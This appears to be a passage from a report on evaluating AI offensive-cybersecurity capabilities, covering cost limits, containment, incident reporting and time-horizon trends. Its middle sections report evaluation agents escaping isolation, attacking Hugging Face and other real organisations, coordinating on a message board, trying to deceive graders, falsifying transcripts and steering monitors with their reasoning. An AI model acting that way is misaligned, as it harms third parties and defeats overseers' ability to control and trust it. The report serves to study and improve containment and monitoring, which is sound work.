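Limiting spending rather than turns also helped DeepSeek v4 Flash, which averaged 145 tool calls per attempt, against 21 for GPT-5.5, at a similar cost. It would probably have scored much lower under a limit of 50 turns.

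Kassianik and colleagues took both scores from a single set of runs. For the lower score, they counted only the solutions that cost no more than $0.80. This shows how a score grows with the budget without more runs, but an agent told that it had only $0.80 might have worked differently and solved more.

The defensive test used BOTS v1, a public set of simulated security logs with 31 scored questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 93.9% of the points. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

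Kassianik and colleagues conclude that extra budget helps much less in defensive investigations than in attacks, but their evidence is thin. They raised the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 in the offensive comparison but from $2.10 to $4.20 in the defensive one, and extra money may matter less once an agent has $2.10. Some models could also answer many of the BOTS questions without looking at the logs, probably from memory, and a bigger budget doesn't help with those.

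Cost per success also doesn't measure how much a model can do. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview's attempts cost an average of $204, so three attempts at all 41 flaws cost about $25,000. It ran its own code on 18 of them, at about $1,400 each. GPT-5.5 in Codex cost about $1,200 in total and succeeded on one flaw. Their costs per success are similar, but there is no evidence that GPT-5.5 would have succeeded on 17 more flaws with another $20,000.

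### Settings that a published result should state

When it explains how to read a time horizon, AISI gives the model, the token limit, the success rate and the kind of task to which the result applies. Readers of any cyber result need at least that much, and usually more:

- The exact version of the model, its reasoning setting, and whether its safeguards were on. Providers sometimes substitute another model without warning, so Lee and Brumley check which one answered and exclude attempts that used the wrong one.
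- The scaffold, including its version, prompts, tools and any reminders. Small details can be hard to pin down even for an open benchmark. Lee and Brumley's paper says that agents see at most 2,000 characters of a command's output, while their website gives a limit of 128 KB.
- Every limit on an attempt, whether the agent knew about it, and how many attempts reached it.
- The number of attempts at each task and how the evaluator combined them. An average, a best of three and a pass@5 can differ widely for the same model.
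- The number of successes as well as the percentage, with an interval and a statement of whether it covers only repeated runs or also differences between tasks.
- The number of refusals, technical failures and excluded runs, listed separately from ordinary failures.
- The total cost, including failed attempts, with the date of the prices and any discount for reused text.

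## Containing the tests and handling what they find

Misbehaviour is more dangerous in a cybersecurity evaluation than on a maths benchmark, where it usually produces only a wrong answer. A cybersecurity evaluation tells an agent to attack computers, sometimes for many hours, and evaluators often switch off the safeguards that would block this work in a released product. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives two further reasons for concern: these tests favour agents that persist and find ways round obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times, which gives rare behaviour many chances to appear. In 2026, agents in several such tests attacked real organisations.

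### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 exploit-building tasks. It had cut the agents off from the internet and meant each one to work alone. They could still install software through an internal package service that had internet access, an arrangement OpenAI had tested and relied on. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used it to reach the internet and leave each other messages.

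OpenAI reports that its models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, ran code on 41 of the site's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The numbers are approximate because the researchers had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts.

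The two accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. Many agents had already worked out the correct flag from ExploitGym's public code. They had also read that the benchmark checks whether an agent used the intended flaw, so they kept looking for a way to deceive the grader. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't make that check, so these agents could have submitted their flags and passed. The containment failure therefore also put the scores in doubt.

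OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. In late May, a team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decided they didn't need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the package service and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them, which is a fair reading of OpenAI's own timeline.

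### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases among 141,006 runs, all in CTF challenges built by Irregular. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the internet was available, so the agents could reach it without breaking out of the test environment.

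Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, which the first search missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

| Model | What it attacked | Whether it recognised the target as real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A third party's system, after it had accidentally made its own target unreachable | It almost always treated the system as part of the exercise |
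| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Yes, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems installed a malicious package it had published, and it then entered a security company's database | It saw strong evidence but kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | An unrelated company's application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Eventually, and it then stopped |

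In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had revised that view. Its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer evidence that the systems were real, and the model still took offensive actions until that evidence was unambiguous. Sealing the network is therefore not a complete fix, because some tests need internet access, and a model that dismisses evidence that systems are real may do damage in them.

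Anthropic notes that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by AISI, which had deliberately given the model internet access.

In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complains that the earliest incident then known went undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggests the company's own systems would have caught it. Anthropic did not find the January incident until August, which strengthens the criticism. The company concedes that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the runs had finished.

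METR (2026) has also scanned its own evaluations and so far found no evidence that agents hacked third parties. This was only an initial scan, and a first search can easily miss a case, as Anthropic's did.

### Pauses and restarts

OpenAI began stopping its active ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked the benchmark from running the next day. It didn't automatically clear lower-risk cyber evaluations to restart. By 26 August, some research work was slowly resuming under new controls. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and had restarted both its internal evaluations and those run by outside testers by 31 August.

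### Designing for containment

Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default. The only connection out of the environment should go to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also tell the model under test to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. They should supervise this attempt closely and ideally run it inside a second sealed environment. An escape attempt is a better check than reading the configuration, since OpenAI's agents got out through flaws nobody knew about.

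For the same reason, one barrier isn't enough, and OpenAI concludes that each security goal needs several independent controls. A package service with its own internet connection doesn't meet this standard, because an agent that takes over the service also gets past the network barrier. A safer design would copy the necessary packages into the environment beforehand and then disconnect it. Runs should not share any service that lets one agent leave something for another.

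Test designers should also make sure that a fictional target can't be confused with a real one. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company partly because its name resembled the fictional target's. Checking invented names against registered domains would have caught this. Designers can avoid the problem altogether by using addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing.

The prompts in Anthropic's incidents never specified which systems the agent was allowed to attack. Anthropic now wants every prompt to list the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits. It also wants limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). A false claim gives the model a reason to think that whatever it reaches is simulated.

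In a replay experiment by Anthropic, explicit prohibitions sharply reduced Opus 4.7's unauthorized actions. Starting from points in the original run, the model acted against the real company in about 69% of replays. Adding a registration record showing a long-established business barely changed this (67%). A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced it to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. But Mythos 5 often went beyond the stated scope in later simulations, so tests still need isolation even when instructions set limits.

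Benchmark designers also need to plan for impossible tasks. Before the July attack, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that each task is solvable in principle. Testers can do this for planted flaws, but not for tests such as FrontierCyber or Zero Energy, which are partly meant to find out whether a way in exists. Those tests need stronger isolation and a reliable way for the agent to give up. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its broken task, but a fault in Anthropic's setup prevented it. It tried seven more times before the run ended.

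A monitor should be able to stop a run without waiting for a person. Anthropic's new monitor blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts someone. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI says its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests.

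Showing a monitor the model's reasoning can greatly change what it flags. When Anthropic ran an existing monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. In the internal research model's case, however, the reasoning revealed the attack. It is therefore safer to run two monitors, one with the reasoning and one without.

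Monitors also need records that the agent can't alter. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. OpenAI says no attempt it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Even so, evaluators should record network traffic outside the environment.

When a contractor runs the test, the developer supplies the model and the contractor supplies the network, so each can assume that the other has checked the connection. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection. A named person should confirm that the test environment is isolated before each evaluation, watch for alerts, and have the authority to stop the run and approve a restart. The results should distinguish runs that a monitor stopped from ordinary failures.

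### Measuring whether a model stays in bounds

After the July attack, OpenAI built a test for the same behaviour. It surrounded the hardest ExploitGym tasks with decoy security infrastructure that the agent had no legitimate reason to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI stresses that both models ran without their normal cyber safeguards, so the figures don't describe ordinary use.

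On 9 September, OpenAI added a broader caution to Astra's system card, saying that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and should be considered alongside the model's remaining failures, its awareness of being tested and the limits of monitoring. The last two are especially relevant here, because a model that suspects a decoy may leave it alone for that reason, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning.

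The number of tests also matters. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give it, but if there were no attempts in 100 tests, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. In July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If one agent in a thousand went out of bounds, 20,000 runs would produce about 20 that did. In July a single agent set up the message board that about 1,200 agents eventually used.

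Anthropic has built similar tests, and they show how poorly a zero on one carries over to another.

| Model | Severely harmful act in a CTF task with no solution in scope | Tried to escape its sandbox during coding work | Attacked a simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape in the coding test but did something severely harmful in a third of the CTF runs. Anthropic warns against taking the percentages literally. The program that runs the CTF test tries to provoke bad behaviour, and whenever the models did serious harm, they had correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake. The tests are more useful for spotting an outlier such as Mythos 5 than for predicting how often a model will misbehave on a real network.

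### Reporting what a test finds

A successful test can leave the evaluator with a working attack on software that people use. While OpenAI was running its internal version of ExploitBench, Astra discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit. OpenAI is reporting both to the maintainers. It also reported the first flaw in its package service to the vendor on 6 July, and later helped the vendor reproduce the problems and check the patches.

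Irregular describes the flaws Astra found in FrontierCyber only in general terms, because some may still be present in systems people are using. The descriptions let readers judge how serious the flaws are without making them easy to find.

If an agent has damaged a real system, the evaluator has to tell the owner as well. Anthropic identified its first three cases by 24 July and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. By the end of the month it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

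Once a reported zero-day becomes public, evaluators can no longer use it to test discovery. Even a saved copy of the old software then tests only whether a model can exploit a known flaw. This gives evaluators a reason to delay their reports, but they should not, because delay leaves real users exposed. While the maintainers prepare the patch, evaluators can run other models on the saved copy, as long as the test is properly sealed.

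### Publishing tasks, methods or scores

Publishing a benchmark can cause contamination and help attackers, and the July attack showed that it can also help agents cheat. The agents learned from the ExploitGym paper and code how grading worked and were able to calculate flags, apparently because OpenAI's runs used the default secret value. Evaluators should replace any such value before running a public benchmark. Benchmark developers can still publish the grading code for inspection as long as each evaluator supplies new secrets.

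Keeping a test private doesn't fully protect it either. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Another agent broke into a stranger's copy of CyberGym to look for a solution left by an earlier run. Evaluators should keep solutions and old transcripts on systems that no agent under test could reach, even if it escaped its test environment.

How much to release depends mainly on whether the flaws still endanger anyone. The evaluator can publish the method and the number of successes first, then release the tasks once most users have installed the patches. Publishing only scores is hard to justify for long, because readers can't tell from scores alone whether the model is capable or the grader is faulty.

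The same choice arises with incident transcripts. Anthropic released the transcript in which Mythos 5 published its malicious package, so that outsiders could check the company's interpretation. In July it withheld the other transcripts to protect the organisations involved.

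## Measuring the trend over time

Comparing models' scores on the same benchmark can show how fast they are improving, but only until they saturate it. A rise from 40% to 60% is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how many easy and hard tasks the designers included. To measure the rate of progress, researchers often use time horizons instead, which describe a model by the length of task it can complete. METR developed the method for software tasks, and other researchers have applied it to hacking.

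### How to calculate a time horizon

1. Time human experts on each task, or ask experts to estimate the time where a trial would cost too much.
2. Run a model on all the tasks, preferably several times each.
3. Fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. On a logarithmic scale, the step from one minute to two is as large as the step from one hour to two.
4. Read off the task length at which the curve passes 50%, 80% or some other success rate. This is the model's time horizon at that rate.
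5. Do the same for other models. Plot the horizons of the models that led the field when they came out against their release dates, and fit an exponential curve. Its growth rate gives the doubling time.

The curve in step 3 is usually a logistic one:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h50 − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, h50 is the 50% horizon, and the slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by e^β. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is:

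h80 = h50 · 2^(−ln 4/β)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of three hours and β is 0.69, which means that each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. The odds are even at three hours, 2 to 1 at 90 minutes and 4 to 1 at 45 minutes, so the 80% horizon is 45 minutes. If β were 1.39, the 80% horizon would be 90 minutes. A published horizon therefore means little without its success rate. The choice of success rate affects the doubling time less, because the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same pace if β is the same for every model.

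A horizon also does not measure how long an agent can work unattended, a misreading that *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, warns against. A model with a three-hour horizon might finish a three-hour task in ten minutes or spend all night on it.

### The first estimates for hacking

In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied the method to 552 tasks, ranging from terminal commands that take an expert about a second to a Cybench task that took the fastest human team 25 hours. He used a logistic curve from item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale, and measured difficulty by human time. In mid-2025, the best models had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every five months since 2019.

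Peters was a software engineer doing this as a hobby project, and he acknowledges its weaknesses. Each model had one attempt per task, with at most 15 or 25 tool calls on the CTF tasks. He estimated most of the human times himself with help from an AI model. Only Cybench had recorded times, and those were for the first team to solve each task in a competition.

A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that these times came from the fastest team, not a typical expert. Peters agreed and added that he had used them as the main reference for his other CTF estimates, which might help explain why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software.

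The objection weakens the six-minute horizon more than the five-month doubling time. If every recorded time is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time changes only if the error depends on the length of the task. A team can divide up a long problem more easily than a short one, so first-solve times may understate the length of long tasks most, which would make progress look slower than it was.

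### The UK institute's series

AISI calculates its horizons from its narrow suite, a private set of self-contained tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. The suite had 96 tasks by July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the make-up of a 70-task subset that AISI keeps for comparisons with older models.

| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
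|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

AISI timed human experts on over a third of the suite's tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports the 80% horizon, which for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

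AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* credits METR's method and uses a 50% success rate. It shows the horizon rising from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It gives a doubling time of roughly eight months as an "estimated upper bound", so the true pace may have been faster. In February 2026, AISI put the doubling time at 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. This later work specifies the exponential trend but not the curve AISI fits to each model, so the formula for h80 may not convert its figures exactly.

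AISI describes the change from 8 months to 4.7 months as an acceleration. But the two estimates are only three months apart, in November and February, and they seem to cover different periods. The eight-month figure apparently starts in 2023, while the newer one excludes everything before late 2024. Progress most likely sped up around the end of 2024, rather than between the two estimates, and the later estimate shows this more clearly. The result may also have changed because the newer figure used measured human times for some tasks, while the *Trends Report* used only expert estimates.

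To check whether any single model was responsible for the 4.7-month doubling time, AISI removed the models one at a time and recalculated. The result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it did not depend heavily on any one model. However, every recalculation used the same tasks and human times, so an error in either would affect them all.

Another check is to fit a trend to older models and see how well it predicts newer ones. *The Customer Is the Builder* does this for coding agents. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later did far better than its own trend predicted. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon in September 2025, doubling every 4.7 months would give a horizon of about 45 minutes in April 2026. The trend line was probably somewhat higher, because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the strongest model of its time. But Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight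 hours or more on every attempt.

In May 2026, AISI said it was unclear whether these two models were an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend. In December, after two models solved Zero Energy, it called the pace since April "striking" and saw no evidence that it would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Progress in 2026 had also outrun AISI's forecasts, which it kept revising upwards, according to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* on the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro. These statements support the view that the April jump was not a one-off, but AISI doesn't seem to have published a new doubling time since May.

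### Why the suite stopped working for the best models

To find a model's horizon, evaluators need tasks long enough for the model to start failing. The longest task in AISI's suite takes a human 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview never failed on those six, and GPT-5.5 had trouble with only one. These results don't show whether a model's success would start to fall at 15 hours or at 150, so AISI reports large upper error bars for both models.

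Even the lower end is uncertain. A model that can solve 80% of all long tasks of this kind and never solves the rest would still have a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of solving all six that AISI happened to choose. AISI also has only a few human timings for these six, so the measurements are weakest in the part of the scale that matters most for new models.

The token limit delays the problem by making models fail more often. But when a model fails because it ran out of tokens, the horizon partly measures how efficiently the model uses tokens. If an evaluator keeps lowering the limit to produce failures, the horizon will eventually measure little besides that efficiency.

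One response is to leave out models that are too strong for the suite. METR's rule, which *The Customer Is the Builder* follows, excludes any model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours. This keeps unreliable numbers out of the fit, but it also removes the models that would show an acceleration, so the trend can look steady when progress is speeding up. A better option is to record such a model's horizon as "at least 16 hours" and use a statistical method that accepts lower limits. The only full solution is to build and time longer tasks, which is expensive. Timing three experts on each of ten 40-hour tasks would take 1,200 hours.

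### Lyptus Research's study

Peters (2025) announced in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* that he and Jack Payne would expand his project by adding real vulnerabilities to the CTF tasks, running each model three to five times and paying for professional time estimates. Peters explains in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that the work led to Lyptus Research, an Australian not-for-profit.

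Lyptus's 2026 study used 291 tasks and involved ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In *Import AI 452*, Clark (2026) lists the benchmarks, including Cybench, CVE-Bench and CyberGym, and quotes the main findings. The 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months from 2019, or every 5.7 months counting only models released since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines.

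To convert a doubling time of *d* months into growth per year, calculate 2^(12/*d*).

| Estimate | Success rate | Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, 2025 | 50% | 2019 to mid-2025 | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | Apparently 2023 to 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
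| Lyptus, 2026 | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, 2026 | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

None of these estimates includes Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5.

### Why the estimates differ

The starting date affects the estimated doubling time most. Lyptus got 9.8 and 5.7 months from the same study by starting the trend in different years. The starting date probably also explains much of the gap between Lyptus's 5.7 months and AISI's 4.7, since Lyptus's recent trend includes models from early 2024, before reasoning models appeared.

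Peters's first study found a doubling time of 5 months since 2019, while Lyptus found 9.8 months. Models improved quickly between the two studies, which should have made the later figure lower if anything, so the difference seems to come from the oldest models. A horizon that doubles every five months and reaches six minutes in mid-2025 must have started in 2019 at a small fraction of a second, which is shorter than any task Peters used. In Lyptus's study, GPT-2's horizon in 2019 was 30 seconds, according to The Decoder. Neither starting figure is a good measure of hacking ability. GPT-2 could only continue a piece of text, and in the first study Peters gave it worked examples for the short tasks and assumed that it would fail every CTF task. Trends that begin in 2024 are more useful because they don't depend on such guesses.

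The two studies also give different results for recent models. If the six-minute figure from June 2025 had doubled every five months, it would have reached about 18 minutes by February 2026, but Lyptus measured about three hours. Some of that tenfold gap may be real acceleration, but the time estimates, the tasks and the limits on each attempt had also changed, so plotting the two results on one chart would exaggerate the models' progress.

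Token budgets also have a large effect on the measured horizon. When Lyptus raised the limit from 2 million to 10 million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder. That is about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent rate. The researchers say the result suggests they are underestimating the rate of progress. The lower limit clearly understates the model's horizon, but it understates the rate only if newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. AISI has found that they do on its ranges.

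These choices matter most when extrapolating the trend. A 3.2-hour horizon must double 3.6 times to reach a 40-hour working week. Starting from February 2026, that would happen in late 2027 if the horizon doubles every 5.7 months, or in early 2029 if it doubles every 9.8 months. Starting from the 10.5 hours that GPT-5.3 Codex achieved with more tokens, the horizon would reach 40 hours by early 2027 at the faster rate. AISI warns that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and the same warning applies to all of these dates.

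### Objections to time horizons

Models find many tasks easy that take people a long time, and fail some that people finish quickly. AISI acknowledges this, calling time horizons "inexact predictors of performance", but uses human time because it considers the alternatives less objective. This is a fair defence of using tasks that people have been timed on, but it is weaker when the times are estimates. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on inferring human times from model performance, includes a prompt that asks a language model to estimate how long each Cybench task would take a security researcher, based on details such as its category and labelled difficulty. Such estimates are quick to produce, but the model may base them on what models find hard, and the scale would then no longer be an independent measure of difficulty.

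A trend based on human time can be useful if human time is related to difficulty on average, and in much the same way for old and new models, even if it doesn't predict every result. Peters found that his curves fitted reasonably well, although the small model o4-mini ranked slightly ahead of the larger o3, probably by chance. If new models become especially good at tasks that are tedious but not difficult for people, the horizon will grow faster than their ability to solve problems that people find difficult.

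The choice of tasks also limits what a trend can show. AISI's narrow suite covers only some of the skills an attacker needs, and different skills may improve at different rates. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures horizons for models that answer without written reasoning, found doubling times from 246 to 387 days depending on the task category. Public tasks may also be contaminated, which Peters considered nearly certain in his study. If newer models have seen more of the answers, contamination raises the measured growth rate as well as the scores.

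AISI's best support for its trend estimate is that METR's software tasks give nearly the same result. AISI used METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4.0 months with Mythos Preview included. Agreement between two separate sets of tasks makes it less likely that either result is due to the particular tasks chosen. But both sets consist of well-defined technical problems that a program can usually grade, so both results could be biased in the same way.

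The small number of models is a less serious problem for recent trends than it first appears. Removing any one model moved AISI's estimate by at most 0.6 months. *Think Fast* also leaves out each benchmark in turn and repeats the analysis using only tasks with real human times. Its main result survived these checks, but an estimate can pass them and still be imprecise. In one version of the analysis, which included longer tasks, the doubling time was 319 days, with an interval from 155 to 612 days.

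Finally, none of the tasks used to measure these horizons includes a defender who might interrupt the attack. A defender might lower every model's horizon without changing the doubling time, but only if models were getting better at avoiding detection as quickly as at everything else. Irregular's evasion results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra suggest that they aren't, so the trend could be considerably slower against defenders. AISI says its evidence doesn't show how these capabilities will translate to defended systems.

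In *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*, Peters makes a more modest case for horizons that holds up against most of these objections. Peters writes that horizons are meant to be understandable, not to settle how dangerous a model is. A policymaker can understand "a six-minute task, half the time" much more easily than a score of 42% on Cybench. But people may trust an understandable number more than the underlying measurements justify.

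### Steps, levels and tokens

The *Trends Report* also measures the trend by success rate at each level of difficulty. In late 2023, models completed less than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, and by 2025 the best completed about half. That year AISI also tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task. These results are easy to explain and don't require precise estimates of how long the tasks take people, but they can't be combined into one rate, and each level saturates separately.

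For its ranges, AISI plots the average number of steps a model has completed against the number of tokens it has used. Unlike a final score, this shows whether a model was still making progress at the token limit, in which case a bigger budget would probably have helped. AISI reports that on The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate intrusion, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. A bigger budget would probably not have helped it much.

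AISI points out that such a plot can't show whether a model stalled because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. An evaluator can investigate this by starting the model just after the step where it stalled. AISI partly did this in an earlier range by testing three parts of the attack separately.

Steps per token is a poor basis for a doubling time. The steps differ in difficulty, so going from 10 to 20 doesn't show that capability has doubled, and no model can complete more than 32. AISI doesn't calculate time horizons from its cyber ranges because it had only two of them in May.

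### The gap between open-weight and closed models

Defenders also want to know how long they have before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best closed ones. To measure this, AISI takes an open-weight model, finds the leading closed model with about the same score, and counts the months between their release dates. In July 2026, AISI reported a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

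| Open-weight model | Closest match on narrow tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, 4 months older | Level with Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

The headline estimate fits GLM-5.2 but is too favourable to DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the cyber range The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not a leader. AISI treats the results from cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges, but they may be more relevant to anyone worried about complete attacks.

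Clark reports that Lyptus found a similar gap earlier in the year, with GLM-5 trailing the closed models by 5.7 months. That lag equals the doubling time Lyptus estimated, so GLM-5's horizon was about half as long as the trend for closed models would predict.

A model can stay the same number of months behind the leader while the difference in capability grows. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the leader's horizon is 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as that of a model four to seven months behind. If the leader's horizon began to double every three months, the same delay would make it 2.5 to 5 times as long.

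The method also works only for capabilities that open-weight models have already matched. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* points out that AISI's estimate of four to seven months is for catching up with models from November 2025 and February 2026, before the jump that came with Mythos Preview. The piece concludes that it is hard to know how long open-weight models will take to match the newer models. Until an open-weight model matches them, an evaluator can report only a minimum gap.

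Later evidence suggests that the harder capabilities are taking longer. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 partly on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But GLM-5.3 had passed Mythos Preview's April score on CyberGym by November. CyberGym is less reliable here because it is nearly saturated.

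Like the NCSC, AISI thinks that open-weight models may catch up with the Astra models in 2027, as Fakti.bg reports in *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so a delay of four to seven months would have them catching up between January and April. AISI's statement is cautious, because it would also fit a delay of more than a year.

Comparing models at the same number of tokens ignores differences in price. A run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, but AISI estimates that it would cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. If V4-Pro succeeds occasionally and failures have no consequences, the practical gap between the models is smaller than the gap measured in months, but the extra attempts don't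 help if V4-Pro always stalls at the same step.

### Linking an old benchmark to its replacement

When evaluators replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, the new scores don't continue the old trend line. Evaluators can connect the two by running some of the same models on both benchmarks, as they would with a fresh set of tasks.

Suppose model A scores 60% on the old test and 20% on the new one, while model B scores 80% and 40%. Odds often convert between tests more neatly than percentages do. A's odds of success are 1.5 on the old test and 0.25 on the new one, and B's are 4 and 0.67, so both models' odds are six times as high on the old test. If model C scores 70% on the new test, its odds are 2.33, so on the old test they would be about 14, or a score of 93%. C can now go on the same chart as every model that took the old test.

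With only one overlapping model, the evaluator could not check the factor of six. If A and B had given very different factors, the two tests would probably be measuring different skills, and no conversion would be sound. The overlapping models also need mid-range scores on both tests. Moving from 98% to 99% roughly doubles the odds, from 49 to 99, so one lucky run can greatly change the conversion. Evaluators should therefore introduce the new test before models saturate the old one.

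No publicly released model had completed AISI's range The Last Ones before April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, released five months later, solved AISI's much harder range, Zero Energy, on every completed run, as cursdeguvernare.ro reports. Nobody can calculate a rate of improvement from these results. None of the three models tested on Zero Energy has an intermediate score, so running them on The Last Ones wouldn't help much. AISI would need a range of intermediate difficulty, or markers for partial credit like Irregular's.

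Evaluators can also keep some old tasks in the new test, as AISI did with its 70-task subset, so that they don't have to rerun the old models. But the retained tasks can become saturated or contaminated, and only eight of AISI's 70 are at expert level. AISI therefore checked its open-weight comparison on all 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as on the subset.

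Time horizons express results in hours of expert work, so they can be compared across tests without linking, provided that both tests measure human time in the same way. The gap between Peters's 18 minutes and Lyptus's three hours shows how far apart two sets of measurements can be, even when the same researcher is involved. Running older models on the new tasks is the safest way to tell a change in the models from a change in how human time is measured.

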